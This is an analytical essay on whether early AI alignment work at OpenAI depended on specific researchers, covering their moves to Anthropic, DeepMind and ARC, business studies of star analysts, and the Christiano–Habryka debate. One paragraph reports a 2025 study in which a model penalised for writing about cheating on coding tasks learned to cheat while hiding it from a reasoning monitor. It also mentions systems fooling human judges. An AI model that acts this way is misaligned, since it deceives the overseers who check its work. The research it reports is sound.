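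Irving's latest move is unusual because his research doesn't seem to have prompted it. He told 80,000 Hours that he left the institute for family reasons, because his partner was better off in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places he could do his work. Even so, two colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined him on the founding team of Resolution, and more have joined since.

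Resolution's plans also show that researchers who leave can't easily take funding or access to the best models with them. The organisation hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, partly to pay for AI systems that will automate much of its research. It expects that laboratories may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who lack strong security, and may withhold some models from outsiders altogether. Its founders would rather accept this disadvantage than join a company, because they want to be free to criticise the laboratories loudly and pursue research the companies neglect.

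### Christiano goes back to theory

Christiano's move is harder to interpret because he changed research topics. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit for theoretical research. He did not rebuild his preference learning work there or start a new team to train language models.

ARC published its first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera, but a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The system's calculations might register the theft even though the video looks normal. The researchers asked how to train the system to tell people what has happened, when people fooled by the video would reward it for saying the diamond is safe. The robot hand that fooled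 OpenAI's judges in 2017 posed a simpler version of this problem.

The research needed time and mathematical skill, but almost no computing. ARC invited outsiders to propose solutions in early 2022, received 197 entries and paid out $274,000 in prizes. Christiano could have started such an organisation in 2016 if a donor had funded it. But by 2021 he already had years of experience and a well-known technique, which made it much easier to attract donors, staff and entrants.

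Irving told Filan that solving ARC's problem might make a system honest about simple things, such as whether a diamond is still in the vault. But if a system drew a conclusion from 100 terabytes of data, he said, people would still need debate or something like it to find the few pieces of evidence worth checking. After leaving OpenAI, Irving and Christiano mainly took up different parts of the problem. Both continued their research, but they no longer had the conversations that had led to the debate proposal.

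ARC also continued after Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Two years later, Resolution still named ARC as an expanding theory organisation.

### Amodei's group rebuilds preference learning

Anthropic is the clearest case of work following the people who left. Amodei and his co-founders started the company in 2021 with no language model of their own, and within about a year it had published two long papers on training assistants.

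*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues, compared models that learned to imitate good answers with models that learned to rank answers from better to worse. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Ranking worked much better on tasks where answers differ in quality by degrees, and its advantage often grew with model size. The researchers had not yet used the rankings for reinforcement learning.

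They took that step in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, April 2022), again with models of up to 52 billion parameters. People held written conversations with the assistant and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers retrained the assistant roughly once a week and collected new choices from conversations with the improved version. The Pong agents of 2017 had also needed continuous feedback, on a smaller scale. Training made the smallest models worse at standard language tests, but the largest ones did as well as before or slightly better.

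Anthropic published its work less than six weeks after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, so it wasn't a copy of that paper, though both companies had started from the same experiments at OpenAI. The InstructGPT paper lists Askell as a co-author, with a note that she did the work while at OpenAI. Anthropic's work is good evidence that researchers could take this research to another company, though whether it counts as independent evidence is a separate dispute.

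In 2022, Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both co-written the 2017 preference paper, worked at Anthropic, but Christiano, Irving and Leike did not. The method therefore no longer depended on Christiano, the paper's first author. It could move with a team that knew how to train large models, as long as someone paid for the computers. Anthropic had raised $124 million from investors in May 2021, far more than a university department could hope to spend on one project.

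### When star analysts change firms

Business researchers have studied the same question with many more people. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. These analysts write reports on companies for investors. Every year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks the best of them by asking large investors whose work has helped them most, so the researchers could see whose ranking fell after they changed employers.

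Analysts are good subjects for such a study because little else changes when they change employers. Most stay in New York, cover the same industry and write for the same clients. Yet 46% of those who switched did poorly the next year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda published a more detailed analysis in 2008 as *Can They Take It With Them?* The effect depended heavily on where the analysts went and on who went with them:

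| Kind of move | What happened to the analyst's performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines, lasting at least five years |
| Alone | Among the largest declines, lasting at least five years |
| To a firm with similar capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| With colleagues | No significant decline |

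One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues that he had spent three days trying to get information from a company. He said his assistant at Merrill could have got it in less than an hour. Analysts who brought their own researchers, salespeople and traders with them had some of this help from the start.

Amodei's group fits the pattern well. Its members moved together, and their output shows no obvious decline. Irving went to a laboratory with similar resources, but his first DeepMind experiments in training language models on human feedback came out in 2022, more than two years after he left OpenAI. In the meantime, he helped build the models those experiments needed. The delay is what the analysts' experience would suggest, because a new employer's resources may be equally good but take time to set up for a particular person's work.

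The comparison has limits. An analyst repeats much the same task every year, while a researcher has to invent a method only once. The rankings are also based on votes by clients, who may have rated some analysts lower because their employer was less famous. People at the top of a ranking tend to fall even if they don't change employers, although the studies could partly allow for this by comparing analysts who moved with those who didn't.

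Groysberg and colleagues found that 85% of the people they interviewed on Wall Street believed an analyst's performance didn't depend on the firm. These people knew the business well, but they were wrong. Christiano, Amodei and Irving may likewise underestimate how much colleagues and tools they took for granted helped them, so the recollections of OpenAI's former staff should be treated with care.

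### OpenAI without its early safety researchers

OpenAI lost four of the five in about two years, starting with Irving and ending with Christiano in 2021. If preference learning at OpenAI had depended on them, it should have stalled after they left.

The work grew after they left. The team Irving had built produced its much better summaries in 2020, after he had gone, and OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT is an imperfect test of whether the work could continue without them, because Christiano contributed to it before he left and is one of its authors. But the work kept expanding. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that aligning OpenAI's products had spread from the alignment team to many other teams and now probably involved more than a hundred people.

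OpenAI also hired a replacement, Leike, from its rival DeepMind. There he had developed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate another system's work. For example, people training a system to write novels would need days to read each draft. With his method, they could first train assistants to summarise the plot and track the characters' development, then use that help to judge the novel.

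Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, around the time Christiano left, and both men co-wrote the paper on summarising books that appeared that September. OpenAI's model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. People could check each step without reading the whole book. The approach combined Christiano's idea of splitting up a task with the reward models that both men had worked on since 2017. People who had read the books gave only about 5% of the model's summaries six points out of seven, roughly the average score for summaries written by people.

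In 2022 Leike's team trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. This was a first step towards both debate and recursive reward modelling, and it came after Irving and Christiano had left OpenAI. Leike, who came from DeepMind, was therefore able to continue much of their research programme. He was hardly a random substitute, though, since he had been Christiano's main partner on the 2017 paper.

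In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team called Superalignment. They gave themselves until mid-2027 to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had about 20 members that summer, far fewer than were working on aligning current products.

Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, December 2023), tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 avoided some of those mistakes, and when the training also reinforced its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

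Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. According to The Next Web, Leike wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Another safety team closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months.

These teams may have closed because they couldn't survive without their leaders. But Leike's complaint suggests that he left because OpenAI had become less willing to support the work. If so, the end of his team shows how much it depended on OpenAI's management, and we can't infer much from it about whether another researcher could have led the team.

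Leike took the weak-to-strong problem with him to Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took it up again in 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Leike is a co-author, as is Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the OpenAI paper. The team measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and student a method closes. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels scores 0.5.

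Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a test about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing what they found. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods in Anthropic's own training system, they found no measurable improvement.

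Wen and colleagues used public Qwen models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. The 2023 experiments had used OpenAI's own models, up to GPT-4. Leike could therefore take his research question with him and study a small version of it without a leading laboratory's models. But he relied on his new employer's best model to do much of the research.

OpenAI's alignment research also continued after he left. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, stayed and published a study with other colleagues in March 2025. They had one model read the reasoning another wrote while working on programming tasks. This exposed much more cheating than looking only at the second model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the second model for writing about cheating, it often learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI still runs an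 alignment research blog, with recent posts on testing models' safety more efficiently and on the need for international coordination.

The company has also continued to recruit from its rivals. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety teams, left in July 2026, and Gizmodo reports that Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, would take over the people who had reported to him. Glaese had worked at DeepMind with Irving, who took OpenAI's methods there seven years before Heidecke left. She was first author on DeepMind's Sparrow paper, and Irving was senior author.

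Irving told 80,000 Hours that if one safety researcher left, the employer would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree, though it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He was talking about companies with large safety teams in 2026. When OpenAI had only two safety researchers, losing either would have been much more serious.

### What universities lose when scientists leave

Departures from OpenAI are hard to interpret partly because the people who left may have been reacting to changes at the company. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied scientists who had no choice about leaving. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. About 15% of scientists lost their positions, including Albert Einstein and Max Born. Some departments lost many people and others none.

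Allied bombing during the Second World War then destroyed buildings at some universities and left others intact. This allowed Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities. He measured both in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output normally varies.

| Loss | Short-term fall in a department's output | How long it lasted |
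|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | About 0.2 standard deviations | Still visible almost 50 years later |
| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

Losing scientists did about four times as much damage as losing facilities, and losing the most eminent ones did even more. This supports the view that people matter more than facilities. It also suggests that a good department can be very hard to rebuild, perhaps because strong researchers attract others.

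OpenAI lost much more than 10% of its early safety leadership, yet it published more alignment research afterwards. It was far better able to replace people than a German university under the Nazis, since it could offer high salaries and had models that researchers wanted to study. It also needed new people mainly to extend an existing method. None of this shows that OpenAI could have replaced Christiano in 2016, before he had published the method.

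Waldinger warns that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. That warning applies to OpenAI's research on GPT-3, but much less to the cheap experiments of 2017 and 2018. The German universities are therefore a reasonable comparison for the founding papers, and that comparison supports giving more credit to the researchers than to the institution.

### Moves between rich laboratories

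Most of the moves after 2019 were from one wealthy laboratory to another. DeepMind had Google's money, and Anthropic soon had its own investors. The moves are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's rivals could support the same research, but little evidence about universities, since none of the five left OpenAI for a professorship. The nearest thing to a test of the research outside a wealthy laboratory is the work that Christiano did at ARC and Irving did at the UK institute, where both relied mainly on theory. They might have chosen theory because they thought it more important, or because it was what they could do best without a large laboratory.

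The timing of the moves is another problem. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that the leading laboratories had become keen to invest in alignment because preference learning had made their models much more valuable. He thought this led them to duplicate one another's work, though it also protected them from groupthink. So when Leike changed jobs in 2024, he entered a job market that his own early research had helped to create. In 2016 there was no profitable product based on human feedback, so an employer would have had to support the research mostly on trust.

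All of the five but Christiano worked at Google Brain or DeepMind before they joined OpenAI. Those jobs are better evidence of what the four could have done without OpenAI than anything that happened after they left it.

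## Without OpenAI, who would have done this work, and when?

If nobody had founded OpenAI in December 2015, Leike would still have taken his job at DeepMind. Amodei and Olah would probably have stayed at Google Brain, and Irving would have stayed there or moved to DeepMind, as he eventually did. Christiano's choice is harder to predict. He was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley and could have stayed at the university, joined Google Brain or DeepMind, or lived on charitable grants.

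Their colleagues would also have worked elsewhere. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who helped write *Concrete Problems*, had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind. The figure comes from a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages between OpenAI's founders. Without OpenAI, Schulman might have taken his knowledge of reinforcement learning to DeepMind, which Leike was about to join.

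### What Google's two laboratories could offer

Google had far more computers than OpenAI. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, estimated in an email that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors and that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50. OpenAI had 600 for a staff of 55, or about 11 each. Sutskever was asking for money to buy more, so he had a reason to make the gap look large. But even if he overestimated Google Brain's total tenfold, it still had about 16 times as many as OpenAI. A DeepMind researcher with 50 processors could have trained agents on all seven Atari games from the preference paper seven times in about a day.

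It is less certain that Google Brain would have given the researchers permission and time for this work. It let Amodei and Olah publish *Concrete Problems*, but a list of problems takes much less staff time than a research programme. Irving's job there was theorem proving, and Amodei had found the company slow. Olah's case is simpler because he wrote only one of the four papers, and he wrote it at Google Brain.

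DeepMind was hiring for safety. In an interview published in March 2018, Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's technical safety team was very small and still being built up when he applied. All three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him for the job, which suggests that they took the appointment seriously. He said that the team still had few people and wanted to hire more, but couldn't find enough candidates who cared about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or similar experience.

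Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was already thinking about AI safety. In January 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and main funders, that publishing AI software openly would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis was criticising a new competitor, so the email is only weak evidence of what he would have funded. Leike's job is stronger evidence.

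Christiano would have been a good candidate for a job at DeepMind. His doctorate was in learning theory, and DeepMind had hired Leike from a similarly theoretical background. DeepMind also employed research engineers to build what its scientists designed, which would have suited someone with a plan for an experiment but little experience running one. Pay wouldn't have been an obstacle. OpenAI's standard offer in February 2016 was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, not much more than DeepMind had offered Schulman.

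The main obstacle to Christiano joining DeepMind was probably its location in London. His closest collaborators lived near San Francisco, and he shared a house with Amodei. He might have preferred to work with DeepMind from California, or to join Google Brain.

### Berkeley, Ought and charitable money

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, which made Berkeley a better place for this research. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $5.5 million over five years. Russell thought a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what they do, which is close to the idea behind preference learning.

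In 2017 researchers at the centre proposed treating the reward a designer writes as only a clue to what the designer wants. Suppose a designer considers only grass and dirt when writing a robot's reward, and the robot then comes across lava. The written reward doesn't show whether lava is acceptable, so the robot avoids it. Christiano would have had colleagues working on a related problem, and Berkeley also had Pieter Abbeel's group, where Schulman had learned deep reinforcement learning.

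Academic laboratories would have had enough computing power to do this work in 2016. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that they had until recently been able to compete with Google, because Google's extra machines had let it run more experiments at once but not larger ones. That had changed by the time he wrote, but the founding papers didn't need large experiments. It would have been harder to persuade doctoral students to spend months managing contractors and working on somebody else's project than to find the computers.

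The research at Ought, the nonprofit on whose board Christiano sat, is an example of what charitable money could support. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted to know whether people can solve a hard problem when each sees only a small part of it. In one experiment, programmers each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person, who had never seen the puzzle. Ought was therefore studying the human role, which OpenAI's 2018 amplification paper had filled with a simple program.

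Ought did its research without needing OpenAI, but it relied on Christiano, whose writing on amplification had inspired much of that research. Ought's work is therefore good evidence that another organisation could have tested amplification, but it offers little evidence that anyone other than Christiano would have invented it.

Christiano could also have worked alone on a grant, as he partly did in 2016. Leike thought this seldom turned out well for people early in their careers. He advised them to learn research at an established institution first, and said the field lacked trained people much more than money. Christiano already had the training, but he would still have needed someone to build the experiments.

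### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The largest charitable grant for AI safety at the time went to OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and became responsible, with one other member, for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

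Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI mainly to gain influence. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed a partnership. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted to be close to a company that employed top researchers and was trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit that description well.

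Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making such a large grant. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI also had other donors, so the grant wouldn't leave it dependent on one.

It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties probably helped Karnofsky understand OpenAI better than most donors did. They may also have made him more inclined to support his friends' employer than a rival or a new organisation, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

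The OpenAI grant could have paid for a lot of work elsewhere. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, so the OpenAI grant would have covered eight grants of that size. At OpenAI's standard pay of $300,000 a year, including the bonus, $10 million would have employed 33 researchers for a year, or about 16 if computers, offices and support staff doubled the cost of each person. OpenAI's safety team at the time consisted of Amodei and Christiano.

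Finding 16 suitable people would have been much harder than paying them. But an independent group of five or six, led by Christiano, with a few good engineers, was affordable. Karnofsky had already named *Concrete Problems* as a guide to the research he most wanted to fund. Such a group could have run the preference experiments, though it would have had trouble building a language model later.

The grant had little to do with the four papers. Amodei and Christiano joined OpenAI before it was made, and the preference paper came out only three months later, from experiments that cost very little. OpenAI had wealthy backers, so without the grant it would probably have needed to raise more money sooner. Karnofsky's presence on the board may have helped Irving expand the safety team in 2018, but Christiano doesn't mention it in his account of the expansion.

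### Safety hiring in the Musk emails

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case made many of the founders' early messages public, and OpenAI released others to defend itself.

The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* often discuss recruitment, but the founders were mostly competing for deep learning experts. In February 2016 Brockman listed what Google, Facebook and Apple were paying and asked how far OpenAI should go to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google Brain. Musk told him to do whatever it took. None of the emails discusses hiring any of the five safety researchers by name.

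Safety appears mainly as a principle. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and that it alone was on course to solve the problem, at least in outline, within three years. He was trying to keep a major donor at the time, and the prediction was far too optimistic.

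The safety researchers had some influence by then. That month, Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens, and that he wanted the staff's support before going further. Musk also opposed the plan, and OpenAI dropped it.

The emails therefore offer little evidence that OpenAI's founders set out to assemble this particular group. The best evidence that they wanted any of the five is Brockman's attempt to recruit Amodei in 2015, which failed at first. Amodei and Christiano may have joined as much to work with each other as because of the founders' plans.

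### Christiano and Habryka on whether it was inevitable

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued about whether someone else would have taken up these problems if the five never had.

Christiano's first premise was that someone would certainly have developed preference learning, at the latest when it became commercially important. His second was that developing it early was still valuable. It let researchers start sooner on the harder problems that follow, and it gave companies a clean method whose goal they could change, when they might otherwise have settled for improvised fixes.

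Habryka thought this looked far from inevitable because adoption was slow between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when only Anthropic, with its former OpenAI staff, followed OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his point. He said teams with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

He also recalled, though he warned that he might be misremembering, that Christiano had earlier argued that if preference learning were holding back commercial AI, researchers who cared only about better products would already be working on it. If Habryka is right that preference learning was a large part of ChatGPT's success, companies had overlooked something very valuable for years. The work that Christiano says "would have got done later when it mattered" might then have taken a long time to arrive.

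Christiano thought that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done this work "or something else equally good". Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and had similar tastes in research. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if someone had persuaded him that it was speeding up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

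Christiano is more convincing here about himself than about OpenAI. Schulman was well qualified to do the work, and nothing in the exchange suggests he would have refused. But he was a co-founder of OpenAI, so his example mainly shows that the company could have managed without Christiano. And if he turned to language models only after GPT-3, he would have started on them about three years after Christiano first tried.

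Habryka also challenged Christiano's view that companies could have managed nearly as well with imitation alone. He cited Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without preference learning, and Habryka concluded that imitation alone wasn't good enough for a product companies could sell. Another participant blamed careless training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older systems trained only by imitation did not. Habryka's argument is weak evidence because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft built Sydney.

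Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of that to preference learning. Christiano's last objection was that Google's decisions, Microsoft's money, the Transformer and OpenAI's existence all mattered too, and that the shares had to add up to 100% of the variation in investment, "not 100000%".

A reader gave the familiar reply that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. A later comment, apparently by Christiano himself, conceded a related point in statistics. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their typical effects don't. Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion. One hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because

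100 × 10² = 100².

Adding the hundred effects directly would give $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation. Large claims about individual causes can therefore all be right at once. Christiano's objection still applies to anyone who treats such claims as shares of the credit. In the same discussion, he suggested a better approach, asking how much investment had moved forward in time and by how long.

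Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka explained that he was thinking of total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought the figure was closer to eight to sixteen weeks.

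### Google's and Meta's chatbots before ChatGPT

The chatbots that other companies built before November 2022 provide a partial test. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and described it in detail in January 2022. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, so Google had a capable model. People rated LaMDA's replies for qualities such as good sense and safety, and the model learned to predict their ratings. It then generated several replies to each message, discarded those with poor safety scores and sent the best of the rest.

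Google had therefore built something very like a reward model, but used it to choose among LaMDA's finished replies. It didn't go on to use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write better ones. A participant in the 2023 discussion cited LaMDA as an example of a decent chatbot trained without RLHF.

Meta released BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, in August 2022. Members of the public could approve or disapprove of its replies as they chatted. Meta's researchers studied how to improve the system with this feedback, but they didn't train it by reinforcement learning against a reward model. DeepMind did train Sparrow that way, but Irving had brought the method with him from OpenAI.

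University researchers came close as well. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on signs that people were enjoying a conversation, such as laughter. Their method also kept the chatbot close to an existing language model, much as OpenAI's did a few months later. But this was two years after the preference paper, so we can't tell from their work how long the field would have taken without it.

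Habryka was right that the leading companies outside Christiano's circle had not adopted the full method. Five years after a public demonstration, Google and Meta were still using simpler methods. But both were already collecting people's judgements to improve their chatbots, so someone would probably have tried the remaining step eventually. Meta's next major chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, used preference learning with more than a million human comparisons in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. By then Meta could follow instructions published by OpenAI and Anthropic, so its speed shows how fast a company can copy a method once it sees a reason to.

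### Do researchers overrate themselves?

Irving thinks that safety researchers at AI companies today overestimate how hard they would be to replace. He told 80,000 Hours that each tends to think "I'm kind of a special snowflake", the only person pursuing a particular agenda, and so feels obliged to stay. He advised them to see themselves instead as safety researchers with broad knowledge.

That advice suits an employer with plenty of other safety staff, so it doesn't apply well to OpenAI in 2017. Nobody there besides Christiano had spent three years thinking about amplification. His ideas had been on a public blog since 2014, but few people outside his circle had tried to build on them.

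A new field also has easy discoveries left to make, and Leike told Wiblin and Harris that AI safety had plenty of "low hanging fruit." If so, the early researchers were hard to replace in any given month, but the next few people to join the field would have found many of the same things. The preference paper is a good example, because its parts were already available. Amplification is a poor one, because it began with a question very few researchers were asking, which was how to supervise a machine more capable than its supervisor.

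### How long the delays might have been

The table below gives estimates of how much later equivalent work would first have been published without OpenAI. These are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody can check them. If they are well calibrated, the true delay would fall within the range about four times in five.

| Work | If OpenAI had never existed | If OpenAI had existed without the main authors |
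|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | 0–3 months | 1–3 years without Amodei and Olah |
| Preference learning | 6 months to 2 years | 1–3 years without Christiano |
| Amplification (the idea) | None | 4 years or more without Christiano, and perhaps never in the same form |
| Amplification (the first test) | 6 months to 2 years | As above |
| Debate | 1–5 years | 2–6 years without Irving |

*Concrete Problems* hardly depended on OpenAI. Without Amodei and Olah, others would have kept listing safety problems, as MIRI did a month later. But a list with Google's backing that appealed to ordinary machine learning researchers would probably not have appeared until another well-connected person wanted to write one.

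At the short end of the range for preference learning, Christiano and Amodei still run the experiment with Leike from wherever they work. At the long end, Christiano goes straight into theory, and Leike or somebody at Berkeley eventually combines the existing parts. Removing Christiano but keeping OpenAI gives a longer delay because, although Amodei, Leike and Schulman had the skills, there is no sign that any of them had his plan.

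Christiano wrote about amplification on his blog before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI could only have affected when somebody tested the idea. Without Christiano, game researchers would still have published the training loop, but Ought would have lost its main source of ideas. DeepMind's recursive reward modelling came from researchers who knew about amplification, so it is not an independent discovery. Researchers would probably have developed something similar once language models became good enough to help people check other models' work, around 2022.

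Debate has the widest range of possible dates because it depended on two people talking. If Irving and Christiano had both worked at Google, they might have had the same conversations within a year. If Irving had stayed on theorem proving while Christiano was at Berkeley, debate might have waited until researchers began training language models to criticise one another's answers. Without Irving, Christiano might have returned to his neglected 2014 essay after AlphaGo Zero showed how well self-play worked.

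The delays in the middle column are also linked, because most of them depend on where Christiano would have gone. If he had joined DeepMind in early 2017, the delays for preference learning and the first test of amplification would have been near the short end of their ranges, and debate would then have depended only on Irving following him there. If he had spent those years on theory, all three would probably have been late.
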